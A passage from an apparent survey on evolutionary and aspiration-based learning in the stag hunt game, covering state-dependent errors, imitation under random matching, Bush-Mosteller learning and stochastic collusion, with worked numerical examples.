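The most damaging criticism targets the assumption that errors are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that errors are usually interpreted as experiments, and that agents surely experiment less when they are doing well. Hunters who already get the highest payoff in the game have little reason to try something else.

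Their example has a = 8, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 6, so the threshold is 0.6 and equal error rates lead to the poorer outcome in the long run. They then let agents err with probability ε in the basin of the poorer outcome and ε^α in the basin of the better one. In a large population, the better outcome lasts in the long run when α is above 3/2, which is 0.6 divided by 0.4.

In the running game, the same reasoning gives a threshold for α of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The probability of leaving hare is roughly ε⁷⁵, and the probability of leaving stag is roughly ε^(25α), which is smaller when α is above 3. If hunters at hare experiment one time in ten, hunters at stag must experiment less than about one time in a thousand for stag to last in the long run. If hunters at hare experiment one time in a hundred, the limit for hunters at stag is about one time in a million (own arithmetic). The hundred hunters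 in the first section who ended up mostly at stag had an α of 4.

Bergin and Lipman prove a much more general result. For any finite process without errors, and any long-run distribution over its states that the process could sustain, there are arbitrarily small error rates that lead to a distribution arbitrarily close to that one. In a stag hunt, suitable error rates can produce all stag, all hare, or any division of time between the two. The selection of hare therefore depends on the assumption about how error rates compare across states, not on the mere presence of small errors.

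One defence is that the error rates must differ greatly to change the result. If hunters at stag err a tenth as often as hunters at hare, and this ratio stays fixed as both rates go to zero, counting errors still predicts the same long-run outcome. Bergin and Lipman accept this but see no general reason why the rates should shrink in proportion. The defence also matters less for a real group, whose error rates have particular values rather than approaching zero. For 100 hunters, the long-run outcome depends on whether the actual error rate at stag is below roughly the cube of the rate at hare.

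When error rates differ between outcomes, the reason they differ affects whether stag or hare is favoured. If errors are experiments by dissatisfied agents, they are rarer at stag, which favours stag. If agents are less likely to make errors that lose them more payoff, as in logit choice, errors are rarer at hare, which favours hare. Bergin and Lipman mention both ideas and conclude that the theory needs an account of why errors occur. They also cite work by Lawrence Blume in which agents experiment less in a state the more often they have visited it. Outcomes that a group happens to visit early then become harder to leave, so history again affects which outcome lasts.

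### Imitation and lucky meetings

The remaining premise is that agents respond to each action's average payoff against the whole population. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) change this premise in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*. Their agents meet one random partner at a time and adjust according to the average payoff each action actually produced. As errors become rare, the population ends up at the payoff-dominant outcome relatively quickly, even when the other outcome is risk-dominant.

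Miękisz explains how this happens in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*. Suppose everyone hunts hare, except for two hunters who go after stag by mistake. If those two meet, each gets 4 while everyone else gets 3. Stag did better on average in that round, so if all agents revise at once, they all switch to stag. A best-reply learner would have seen only two stag hunters among 100 and stayed with hare.

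However large the population, it can switch from hunting hare to hunting stag after only two hunters err, if those two happen to be paired with each other. Switching back takes many more errors. With 100 hunters, hare does better on average only if at least 21 hunters err and nearly all of them are paired with stag hunters, who then catch nothing. If each hunter errs one time in a hundred, the population switches from hare to stag after about 500 rounds on average and then keeps hunting stag for more than 10²⁰ rounds (own arithmetic).

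This reversal depends on chance in who meets whom, and several changes to the model remove it, such as making the group very small. With four hunters, a single error is enough to end the stag hunt, because the stag hunter paired with the one who erred gets nothing, which lowers the average payoff for stag to about 2.67. Miękisz proves that the risk-dominant outcome is stochastically stable below a certain group size, which is five in the running game.

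Agents can also hunt several times before they compare payoffs. If they hunt four times, the same two stag hunters have to meet all four times to beat the average payoff for hare, and the population takes about 500 million comparisons to leave hare instead of about 500 (own arithmetic). As the number of hunts per comparison grows, the model approaches that of Mailath and colleagues, and hare is again stochastically stable. More careful evaluation therefore makes cooperation less likely here, because it corrects the agents' mistaken impression that stag is already the better choice.

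Miękisz also finds that the timing of revisions affects the outcome. If only one agent can revise at a time, a lucky pairing can add at most one stag hunter before the pairs change, so the population needs a long run of lucky rounds to reach the threshold. In a population of fixed size, this run has some fixed probability. When errors are rare enough, the long-run outcome therefore still depends on how many errors it takes to switch between conventions, and the population settles on stag. But if the error rate is fixed and the population grows, the run becomes so improbable that nearly everyone hunts hare in the long run. Miękisz concludes that predicting the outcome requires knowing both the number of players and the error rate.

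The copying agents in the previous section showed no such bias towards stag because their population was so large that luck in pairing averaged out.

### Errors and revision rules as design choices

Modellers have to guess the error rates and revision rule of people or animals, but a designer sets many of these for artificial agents. Reinforcement learners, for instance, need some way to keep trying actions that don't currently look best. A common method is to take a random action with a small fixed probability, which is close to the equal error rates of Mailath and colleagues. Another, called softmax, uses the logit formula. If agents that explore in either way also respond to the average behaviour of their partners, the classical result gives a reason to expect them to end up at hare in small groups, or in networks where each agent deals with a few neighbours. In a large, well-mixed population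 with little exploration, it gives no reason to expect agents that start at stag to leave it within any realistic time.

Designers often reduce exploration during training. If they reduce it fast enough, the group stops moving between outcomes and stays at whichever one it occupied when errors became too rare to dislodge it. The starting mix then affects the result again, much as it does in a population without errors.

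Artificial agents' errors may also not be independent. If many agents are copies of one program and draw on the same source of random numbers, they can all try the other action in the same round. One random event can then produce all the errors needed to cross the threshold, so the number needed is a poor guide to which outcome lasts. Suppose 100 agents switch together one time in a thousand and otherwise err independently one time in a hundred. They leave hare about as often as stag, so they spend about half of their time at each. If they switch together only when they are at hare, they spend nearly all of their time at stag (own arithmetic).

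A designer who wants agents to settle on stag without coordinating them could instead have each agent experiment often after low payoffs and very rarely after high ones, as in Bergin and Lipman's example. Each agent would then need a standard that counts the 3 it always gets from hare as a low payoff.

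## Fixed aspiration levels: learning from satisfaction and disappointment

An agent's aspiration level is the payoff it treats as satisfactory. An aspiration-based learner tends to repeat an action whose payoff met this level and to drop one whose payoff fell short. It needs to know only its own action, payoff and aspiration level, not its partner's actions or the success of others, so it uses less information than an imitator or a belief-based learner.

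An aspiration-based learner compares its payoff with a fixed standard instead of maximizing it. Among hare hunters, a best-reply learner stays with hare because hare pays 3 and stag would currently pay 0. An aspiration-based learner with a standard of 3.5 moves away from hare because 3 is below its standard, even though stag would pay less. Two hunters can therefore leave hare without either of them making a mistake.

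The idea goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who concluded from animal experiments that satisfaction strengthens the link between a situation and a response and discomfort weakens it. It may also describe how people learn. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) uses reinforcement learning to explain why people's cooperation in group experiments depends on how much others cooperate.

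### The Bush-Mosteller rule

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller put this kind of learning into a formula in 1955. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, analyze a version with two steps. The agent first turns its payoff into a stimulus s, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how satisfying the payoff was:

s = (payoff − aspiration) / (largest distance between the aspiration and any payoff in the table).

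It then changes its probability p of hunting stag. The size of the change also depends on a learning rate l between 0 and 1. There are four cases, which *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* also sets out, without a separate learning rate:

| Action taken | Satisfied (s ≥ 0) | Disappointed (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | p + (1 − p)ls | p + pls |
| **Hare** | p − pls | p − (1 − p)ls |

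A satisfied agent raises its probability p of repeating the action by ls(1 − p). A disappointed agent lowers p by l|s|p. An agent disappointed with hare therefore becomes more likely to hunt stag, even if it has never caught one.

### Three aspirations in the running game

Let two hunters each start with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag and a learning rate of 0.5. The table gives the stimulus from each result, followed by the hunter's new probability of hunting stag (own arithmetic):

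| Result for the hunter | Aspiration 2 | Aspiration 3.5 | Aspiration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint stag, payoff 4 | +1, rises to 0.75 | +0.14, rises to 0.536 | −0.2, falls to 0.45 |
| Hare, payoff 3 | +0.5, falls to 0.375 | −0.14, rises to 0.536 | −0.4, rises to 0.6 |
| Stag alone, payoff 0 | −1, falls to 0.25 | −1, falls to 0.25 | −1, falls to 0.25 |

With an aspiration of 2, payoffs of 4 and 3 are both satisfactory, so the pair can settle on either outcome. In about one run in 12, the hunters catch a stag together in every round. But a hunter who starts with hare and is satisfied with the result can keep hunting hare forever.

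The hunters are more likely to end at hare, especially if they learn slowly. Chance events then largely cancel out, and each hunter's probability of choosing stag follows its average change. At an aspiration of 2, the larger of the two probabilities always falls on average, so slow learners drift to hare from any starting point short of certainty (own arithmetic). Two best-reply learners who both start at 0.8 would end at stag, but these learners would not, because stag sometimes disappoints them and hare never does.

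At an aspiration of 3.5, only hunting stag together is satisfactory. A hunter becomes more likely to choose stag after a successful stag hunt, because the result satisfied it, and after hunting hare, because the result disappointed it. Only hunting stag alone makes it less likely to choose stag, but that effect is seven times as strong as either of the others. The average changes cancel when each hunter chooses stag a third of the time. A pair that stays near this point earns about 2.44 per round each, less than the 3 each would get from always hunting hare (own arithmetic).

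At an aspiration of 5, no payoff is satisfactory, so no outcome lasts. Even two hunters certain to hunt stag would drop to a 0.9 probability of doing so after one successful hunt. Slow learners hover around a 0.44 probability of stag and again earn about 2.45 (own arithmetic). *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* reports similar behaviour in another coordination game. Agents stuck to one action when aspirations were at the lowest payoff or halfway to the highest, but behaved more randomly when aspirations were at the highest payoff or above it.

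Raising a low aspiration can hurt cooperation before it helps. With an aspiration of zero, no payoff in the game disappoints, and the average change in a hunter's probability p of hunting stag is proportional to p(1 − p)(4q − 3), where q is its partner's probability. This is the replicator dynamics again, with its threshold of 0.75. Izquierdo and colleagues credit Börgers and Sarin with showing the general link between the two models. If two slow learners start with equal probabilities, the threshold rises to about 0.83 at an aspiration of 0.5 and reaches 1 at an aspiration of 1. At aspirations from 1 to 3, they always drift to hare (own arithmetic). Hare itself starts to disappoint only when the aspiration is above 3.

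### Stochastic collusion

Once hare disappoints, the hunters still have to get from frequent mismatches to reliable cooperation. Flache and Macy (2002), in *Stochastic Collusion and the Power Law of Learning*, argue that this can happen by chance, through what they call stochastic collusion. The hunters' behaviour wanders until they happen to cooperate several times in a row. Each success makes the next more likely, and after enough of them cooperation sustains itself. Flache and Macy found stochastic collusion both in the Bush-Mosteller model and in one by Roth and Erev, in which agents learn less as they succeed and more as they fail.

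Their simulations covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. In a companion paper of the same year, they paired identical Bush-Mosteller learners and measured the share of runs that "locked" into mutual cooperation. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, this share reached 100 percent in some experiments. One Prisoner's Dilemma examined at length in the companion paper pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator, and both agents have an aspiration level of 2.

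In that game, mutual defection disappoints both agents, so both become more likely to cooperate. If only one cooperates, the defector is very satisfied and the cooperator very disappointed, so both become more likely to defect. These effects balance when each agent cooperates with probability 0.37. To escape this equilibrium, the pair needs an unbroken run of mutual cooperation.

The same four payoffs, rearranged, give a Chicken and a stag hunt. The table compares all three at an aspiration of 2, and adds the running game at 3.5. The last column gives the chance that a pair at the balance point will cooperate in the next round and in every later one, with a learning rate of 0.5 (own arithmetic, except for the 0.37):

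| Game | Stimulus from mutual cooperation | Balance point | Chance of unbroken cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | +0.5 | 0.37 | 1 in 670 |
| Chicken | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 120 |
| Stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3, 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 in 12 |
| Running game, 4, 0, 3, 3 | +0.14 | 0.33 | 1 in 18 billion |

Of the three dilemmas, the stag hunt is the easiest for these learners because mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff and therefore the strongest reinforcement. In the other two, an agent gets the strongest reinforcement by exploiting its partner.

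The running game is also a stag hunt, but escape is far harder. Hare is worth so much in this game that, with any aspiration level above its value, hunting stag together satisfies the players only slightly, while a lone stag hunter's disappointment is just as strong. The last column overstates the difficulty somewhat, because rounds in which both hunt hare also raise both players' probabilities of hunting stag. If a run can include those rounds, its chance is about 1 in 3.6 million (own arithmetic). Success in the easier stag hunt is therefore weak evidence that aspiration-based learners would reach stag here.

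The two sociologists also found that stochastic collusion works only in a narrow range of aspirations. If the aspiration is too low, agents settle for a poorer outcome, and if it is too high, even mutual cooperation disappoints them. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, the aspiration must be above the maximin payoff, the most an agent can guarantee itself, and below the payoff from mutual cooperation. That range is 1 to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken above, 1 to 4 in the easier stag hunt, and only 3 to 4 in the running game.

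The exact aspiration level matters even within these limits. If two hunters in the running game start at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.5, the chance that they hunt stag together from then on is about 1 in 3,400 at an aspiration of 3.1, 1 in 13.5 million at 3.5, and less than 1 in 10³⁹ at 3.9 (own arithmetic). The chance falls because success only slightly reinforces stag hunting when a hunter aspires to almost the full value of a share.

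When aspirations are below the range, the outcome depends on the game. At an aspiration of 0.5, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the easier stag hunt can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In Chicken, mutual defection can't last because it pays 0, but one agent can keep exploiting the other because the exploited agent is satisfied with its payoff of 1 (own arithmetic).

### How fast the agents learn and how long they play

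"Locked in" needs a more careful definition because, under the Bush-Mosteller rule, a probability that starts between 0 and 1 can approach either value but never reach it. Every outcome therefore remains possible after any finite number of rounds. Izquierdo and colleagues began their study because this seemed to contradict the reported lock-in rates. They suggest that runs that reached certainty may have done so through rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

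They distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, each agent chooses one action with certainty and both are satisfied with the result, so neither ever changes. A self-correcting equilibrium is a pair of probabilities at which the changes cancel out on average, and to which the system tends to return after a small disturbance. In the running example with an aspiration level of 3.5, the only self-reinforcing equilibrium is for both agents to always hunt stag, and the point where each hunts stag a third of the time is self-correcting.

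Flache and Macy's definition required only that the average changes cancel and that both reward and punishment be possible. Izquierdo and colleagues added the requirement that the system return, and they show why it is needed with the easier stag hunt at an aspiration of 0.5. The changes cancel when both agents choose stag with probability 0.5, but the agents tend to move to stag if both probabilities are slightly higher, and to hare if both are slightly lower. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Expected Motion in 2x2 Symmetric Games Played by Reinforcement Learners* draws these average movements for payoffs, aspirations and learning rates that the user chooses.

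Close to full cooperation, a hunter's probability of hunting stag can fall on average even though it usually rises. Suppose both hunters in the running game have an aspiration of 3.5 and a 0.95 probability of hunting stag. About 90 percent of the time, they catch a stag together and each probability rises by less than 0.004. But about 5 percent of the time, a given hunter hunts stag alone and its probability drops to 0.475, which is enough to make the average change negative (own arithmetic). Cooperation therefore depends on an unbroken run of joint stag hunts in which the chance of a mismatch shrinks quickly enough.

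Izquierdo and colleagues give a method for calculating the chance that such a run lasts forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, two agents who each start at a 0.9 probability of cooperating have about a 44 percent chance of never defecting again. If the run breaks, they can start another later, so when the aspiration is in the right range, they end in mutual cooperation with probability 1 if they play long enough. *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007) proves this. Where several self-reinforcing equilibria exist, the starting probabilities affect which one the pair reaches.

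How long agents take to reach cooperation depends heavily on the learning rate. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma 1,000 times at each of two rates, with both agents starting at a 0.5 probability of cooperating. At a learning rate of 0.5, the agents in almost all runs were close to certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At a rate of 1/16, their probabilities were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds. Agents at both rates must eventually reach cooperation, but the slower runs showed no sign of approaching it.

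Slow learning delays escape because each success adds little confidence, so the pair needs many more successes before a mismatch becomes unlikely. In the running game at an aspiration of 3.5, the chance that two hunters at 0.5 go on to hunt stag together in every round is about 1 in 9,700 at a learning rate of 0.9 and less than 1 in 10⁵⁶ at a rate of 1/16 (own arithmetic). For slow learners, the self-correcting equilibrium is the realistic prediction, even though the theorem implies that they hunt stag in the infinite long run.

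*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) finds the opposite effect of slow learning in pairs who play a stag hunt without knowing the payoffs. Its agents have no aspirations, so whatever payoff they get, they become more likely to repeat the action, by an amount that grows with what that action has earned them so far. When stag paid four times as much as hare, about half of the fastest learners ended at stag, compared with about 90 percent of pairs with a learning rate of 0.1. Errors also helped the fastest learners, most of all when each agent took the wrong action 20 to 30 percent of the time.

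The two results are consistent if slow learning makes agents follow their average tendency. In the game without aspirations, agents start with a 0.5 probability of choosing stag. If stag pays more than twice as much as hare, they tend towards stag, so slower learning helps them. In the running game, stag pays only a third more than hare, so slow learners without aspirations should drift to hare (an inference from the paper's rule). With a fixed aspiration of 3.5, the average tendency leads agents to a point where their choices often mismatch, and fast learners do better because chance can move them away from it.

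### When agents sometimes err

So far, the agents have chosen at random according to their probabilities but have always carried out their choice. Izquierdo and colleagues also let each agent take the action it didn't choose, with a small probability. In all three dilemmas, these mistakes prevent the pair from settling permanently on any outcome. An endless run of mutual cooperation now has probability zero, and the share of time the pair spends near each outcome no longer depends on where it starts.

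In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an aspiration of 2 and an error rate of one in a thousand, agents with a learning rate of 0.5 moved away from cooperation after an error but soon returned to it. Agents with a learning rate of 0.25 usually took many rounds to return. Agents cooperated less as errors became more frequent, because an interruption does little harm only if the pair can quickly resume cooperating.

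Errors can also change which outcome lasts. Izquierdo and colleagues lowered the aspiration to 0.5, so that both mutual cooperation and mutual defection were satisfactory, and started both agents at 0.9. Without errors, about 70 percent of runs ended in cooperation and 30 percent in defection. With errors, their simulations suggest that only mutual defection is stochastically stable. One mistaken defection is enough to unsettle a cooperating pair, but a defecting pair leaves defection only if both agents err at once, because an agent that cooperates alone gets nothing and becomes less likely to cooperate again.

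The running game works the same way at an aspiration of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5 (own arithmetic). If one hunter in a settled stag-hunting pair takes a hare by mistake, the hare satisfies it and its probability of choosing stag drops to 0.75, while its partner, left hunting stag alone, drops to 0.5. A settled hare-hunting pair changes only if both hunters go after stag by mistake in the same round, which raises each one's probability of stag to 0.5. Hare hunting should therefore last far longer than stag hunting when errors are rare.

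An aspiration of 3.5 keeps the hunters from settling on hare, but a single mistake can still disrupt stag hunting. The abandoned hunter's probability of hunting stag again drops to 0.5. The hunter who erred is disappointed with its hare and remains certain to hunt stag, yet the pair has only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of recovering without another mismatch (own arithmetic). Usually, the pair returns to frequent mismatches until it has a new lucky run. If errors are much more frequent than such runs, the hunters will spend almost no time in stable cooperation.

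Several of Flache and Macy's claims still hold under this analysis. Agents who learn only from their own satisfaction can find cooperation by chance, but only within a limited range of aspiration levels, and they take longer when they learn more slowly. The idea that a pair is permanently locked into cooperation once it finds it does not hold, because the pair is certain to keep cooperating only in the limit of endless play without errors.

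Izquierdo and colleagues cite other theoretical results for a broader family of aspiration models, in which mutual cooperation is a common long-run outcome in all three dilemmas and sometimes the only outcome. Those models assume inertia, a bias towards repeating the most recent action. The Bush-Mosteller model has no such bias, so the results don't carry over to it.

### Does a suitable aspiration require knowing the payoffs?

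Although this learner needs no payoff table, it may be hard to set up for an unfamiliar game. An aspiration of 3.5 works only because it lies between the value of a hare and the value of a share of the stag. A level picked at random between 0 and 4 would fall in that range one time in four (own arithmetic). The formula for the stimulus also uses the largest distance between the aspiration and any payoff, which must be known or estimated.

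This objection is strong when the level is fixed. The agent doesn't need information about the game, but whoever sets its aspiration level does, and that level can become wrong if the payoffs change. If the value of a hare rises from 3 to 3.6, a hunter with an aspiration of 3.5 can settle for hare. If a share of the stag falls to 3.4, neither animal satisfies the hunter.

The designer doesn't need to know the whole payoff table, however. If they know only that the best possible payoff is 4, they could set the aspiration just below 4, so that hare never satisfies the agents as long as it is worth less than the aspiration. In theory, agents that make no errors would then eventually reach stag, but in practice they might never do so, because an aspiration close to 4 makes success too weak a reinforcement. To make cooperation likely within a reasonable time, the designer also needs to know roughly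 what a hare is worth, so that they can set the aspiration only slightly above that value.

Choosing a good aspiration level may also require knowing about the partner, because an aspiration high enough to keep an agent from settling on hare can lower its payoff if the partner is content with hare. Suppose one hunter has an aspiration of 2 and the other 3.5. The first can settle on hare for good, since a hare always satisfies it, while the second will keep trying for stag. If the second learns slowly, it will hunt stag about 27 percent of the time and earn about 2.18 per round on average, although it could have had 3 for certain by always hunting hare (own arithmetic).

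*Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* studies the S-algorithm, a related method in which the agent searches for a suitable aspiration level. Agents that use it reach efficient outcomes with each other if the game and their initial aspirations meet certain conditions. The method can't guarantee security in every game against every partner, so the paper adds occasional errors to create a version that can.

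A designer who knows the payoffs and controls both agents can avoid most of these difficulties, but could also simply program both to hunt stag. Fixed aspirations are more useful when the designer knows the range of payoffs but not which actions produce them. In less familiar games, agents have to learn their aspiration levels from experience. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) takes this approach, and found that adding an aspiration factor made stag more common in a simulated stag hunt.

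## Aspirations that adjust, and aspirations in whole populations

A fixed aspiration leads to stag in the running game only if someone sets it between 3 and 4. Agents that don't know the payoffs could instead take their standard from experience, by moving it a little towards each new payoff:

new aspiration = old aspiration + μ × (payoff − old aspiration).

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the aspiration adjusts. The aspiration is a running average of payoffs in which older payoffs gradually lose weight.

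Aspirations rise after good outcomes and fall after a long run of poor ones. A pair that catches a stag every round comes to expect a payoff of nearly 4, so a hare would disappoint both hunters. A pair whose choices often mismatch earns little, and once its aspirations sink to 3, hare satisfies both hunters and they can settle on it.

For slow learners who follow the Bush-Mosteller rule, the second effect does more harm. With an aspiration of 3.5, they hover around hunting stag a third of the time, and each earns about 2.44. If μ is 0.001, their aspirations fall from 3.5 to 3 in about 850 rounds (own arithmetic). The lucky run of joint hunts that could have taken them to stag is far too rare to expect in that time. The first effect hurts them too, because a joint hunt hardly reinforces stag when a hunter's aspiration is already close to 4.

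### When one success is enough

The outlook for cooperation is better if a single satisfying payoff is enough to make an agent repeat its action. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma study such agents in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (2011). An agent keeps its action as long as the payoff exceeds its aspiration, and otherwise experiments with a probability proportional to its dissatisfaction. The aspiration is a fading average of past payoffs, with occasional random shocks. Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo (1998) had already combined slowly adjusting aspirations with occasional shocks.

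A simplified version shows why aspirations have to adjust slowly. Suppose two hunters start with aspirations of 3.5, a disappointed hunter switches half the time, and a hunter is satisfied by a payoff equal to the aspiration. Until their first joint stag hunt, they have a one in four chance of achieving it in each round, and it satisfies both for good. But their aspirations fall while they search. If μ is 0.1, about one time in four one of them becomes content with hare before they hunt stag together. If μ is 0.01, this happens less than one time in a thousand (own arithmetic).

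These hunters don't need to be told that the useful range of aspirations is 3 to 4. If both start with an aspiration of 10, every payoff disappoints them at first, so they try both actions. Their aspirations then sink through the useful range, and if they sink slowly, a joint hunt will almost certainly occur on the way. But if both start with an aspiration of 2, the first hare satisfies them, and their aspirations climb to 3 and stop there (own reasoning).

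Shocks can move a pair from hare to stag, though this is harder in the running example than in other stag hunts. Suppose a shock raises one hunter's aspiration from 3 to 3.5. That hunter tries for stag, catches nothing, and eventually becomes content with hare again. Its partner has earned 3 throughout and has no reason to change, so the pair reaches stag only if a second shock hits the partner before the first has worn off.

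In the variant where a hare is worth slightly more when the other hunter goes after stag, one shock can be enough, because the better hares raise the partner's aspiration and ordinary hares then fall short of it.

A small shock rarely makes a pair give up stag permanently. If one hunter's aspiration jumps to 4.2, both hunters are soon disappointed and start to switch. But once that aspiration falls back below 4, the next joint hunt satisfies both. Small shocks therefore favour stag in the long run, unless they are so rare that two almost never overlap (own reasoning).

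### Aspirations that the outcome confirms

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, keep aspirations fixed during play instead of modelling how they adjust. They look for aspirations that equal each player's long-run average payoff, and regard these as the resting points of a fuller model in which aspirations change.

Many aspirations would pass this test if players never made mistakes. Two hare hunters who expect 3 and get 3 have no reason to change, and the same is true of any other pair of actions if both players get what they expect. Bendor and colleagues therefore add rare trembles, in which a player forgets what it has learned and draws a new probability for each action at random. Their weaker requirement is that aspirations match average payoffs only in the limit as trembles vanish. The stricter one also requires a sequence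 of matching aspirations while trembles still occur.

An outcome can pass if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone and no other outcome gives both players more. In the running game, all stag meets both conditions because its payoff of 4 is more than the 3 from hare and is the highest available. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also passes, although each player would gain by defecting alone.

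Bendor and colleagues explain how cooperation survives there. When one player tries defection, it earns more than it aspired to and is inclined to continue. Its partner earns less than it aspired to and soon defects as well. Now both fall short of their aspirations and are inclined to return to cooperation at about the same time. Neither player observes or plans anything, although the sequence looks like deliberate punishment. In a stag hunt, the first deviation is less tempting, since a hunter who expects nearly 4 and takes a hare gets only 3.

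Bendor and colleagues find that only a few long-run outcomes remain in coordination games, and for some payoffs only one. When more than one remains, the starting point matters despite the trembles. The running game looks like such a case, because an aspiration of 3 equals the payoff from hunting hare, and a tremble by one hunter doesn't change what its hare-hunting partner earns (own reasoning).

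The argument depends on the same two players meeting again. In a large population where partners change, no one responds to a deviation in a way that would undo the gain from it.

### Disappointment that only slows learning

Under the Bush-Mosteller rule, disappointment makes an action less likely. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, analyzes an algorithm in which every payoff makes the chosen action more likely, but a disappointing payoff does so much less. Each agent takes three steps per round:

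1. **Action.** With a small probability λ, the agent picks an action at random. Otherwise it follows its current probabilities.
2. **Strategy.** The agent receives a payoff u, possibly with some noise, and compares it with its aspiration ρ. If x is the probability of the action it took, x rises by ε(1 − x)φ, where ε is a small step size. The factor φ equals u if u is at least ρ. Otherwise it is u + ζ(u − ρ), or a small positive number h if that is larger. The constant ζ sets how heavily disappointment counts.
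3. **Aspiration.** The aspiration moves towards the payoff by the fraction εν.

The number ν must shrink towards zero along with ε, so that aspirations move much more slowly than strategies. An agent then remembers how good the previous outcome was while it tries something else, and it doesn't quickly form a habit around a worse action. In Chasparis's simulations, ε and ν are both 0.06. With these values, an agent used to a payoff of 4 that gets 1 ten times in a row still aspires to about 3.9. If its aspiration moved as fast as its strategy, it would aspire to only 2.6 (own arithmetic).

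The first part of Chasparis's two-part study, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, proves that as random actions become rare, agents spend nearly all their time in states where each takes one action with certainty and aspires to exactly the payoff from that action. It doesn't prove that agents choose stag, because it leaves open how their time divides among those states. The companion paper shows that in two-player coordination games, the payoff-dominant outcome is the only stochastically stable one in the limit, even when the other outcome is risk-dominant.

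The proof compares how hard each change of habit is. The chance that an agent keeps up a new action long enough for it to become a habit is roughly

e^(−η/(εφ)),

where η is a constant of about 1.6. To leave either all stag or all hare, one hunter has to form a habit that disappoints it, for which φ is h. This is equally hard in both cases. From the resulting mismatch, the pair reaches stag if the hare hunter switches and earns a, or hare if the stag hunter switches and earns d. The first change is easier because a is larger than d. The payoffs b and c, which also affect risk dominance, drop out of the comparison.

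Without the aspiration factor, agents reinforce each action in proportion to its payoff. Chasparis proves that hare is then the only stochastically stable outcome whenever it is risk-dominant (a − c < d − b).

The theory requires all payoffs to be positive, so it doesn't cover the running game as it stands. Adding 1 to every payoff gives 5, 1, 4 and 4, which meets the conditions and leaves the threshold at 0.75. The theory then predicts hare without the aspiration factor and stag with it (own arithmetic).

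Chasparis simulated a game with a = 5, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 4, in which hare is risk-dominant and the threshold is 0.6. He ran 10 simulations for each length of play, with and without noise in the payoffs. Agents seldom hunted stag together without the aspiration factor. When it was included, the share of rounds in which they did approached 100 percent as the simulations lengthened, and they often first reached stag early.

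The simulated agents are very unlikely to have left hare by the route in the proof. With h at 0.04, the chance that one agent forms a disappointing habit is below 1 in 10²⁹⁰ by the formula. More plausibly, both agents explored at once. When both are settled on hare, each picks stag at random about one round in 50, so both pick it in the same round about once in 2,500 rounds. Each then gets 5, and its probability of choosing stag jumps from near zero to 0.3. But if two settled stag hunters both try hare, each gets 4 instead of the 5 it expected, and its probability of choosing hare rises to only 0.0024 (own arithmetic).

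When both agents are hunting stag, a single mistake also does little harm. The abandoned hunter's payoff of 1 still slightly strengthens its habit of hunting stag. By contrast, under the Bush-Mosteller rule with a learning rate of 0.5, being abandoned once halved the probability of hunting stag. Chasparis's result is the strongest argument in this section that adjusting aspirations can lead a pair to stag, though its proof takes several quantities to zero one after another. He notes that smaller steps make agents switch less but take longer to reach stag, perhaps too long for engineering use.

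### Large populations and weak responses

Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, ask what aspirations do when many agents meet at random. All agents have the same fixed aspiration α. In each step, one agent compares α with its expected payoff π against the current population and switches to the other action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−ω(α − π))).

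The number ω measures how strongly payoffs affect behaviour. If it is zero, agents switch half of the time whatever they earn. Du and colleagues derive their main result for values close to zero, which biologists call weak selection. In a two-player game, agents then choose stag more often than hare on average if

a + b > c + d.

This is the condition for all stag to be risk-dominant. In the running game, 4 + 0 is less than 3 + 3, so hare is more common.

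The aspiration level doesn't appear in the condition. With weak responses the population stays close to an even split, and a higher aspiration makes stag hunters and hare hunters more likely to switch by the same amount, so the extra switches cancel out. Du and colleagues find that the aspiration level affects the population's behaviour once ω is large enough for higher-order terms to matter.

"More common" is a modest claim here. In a large population with ω = 0.1, about 48.8 percent of agents hunt stag in the running game at any time (own arithmetic). The agents keep switching, and the population does not converge on either action.

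*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* extends the condition to agents with different personal aspirations and to networks in which some links matter more than others. In its simulations, with b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, the first action became the more common one when a passed 6, as the formula predicts. So under weak selection, giving some agents higher aspirations than others doesn't make stag the more common action when the condition favors hare.

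In larger hunting parties, aspiration-driven agents and imitators can favour different actions. Du and colleagues' condition for aspiration-driven agents gives more weight to groups with an even mix, because the population stays near an even split. The condition for imitation gives equal weight to every possible number of stag-hunting companions. Suppose groups have five members, three stag hunters are enough, each successful stag hunter earns 4, and a hare is worth 2.5. Aspiration-driven agents then hunt stag more often than hare, while imitators do the opposite (my calculation from the two conditions).

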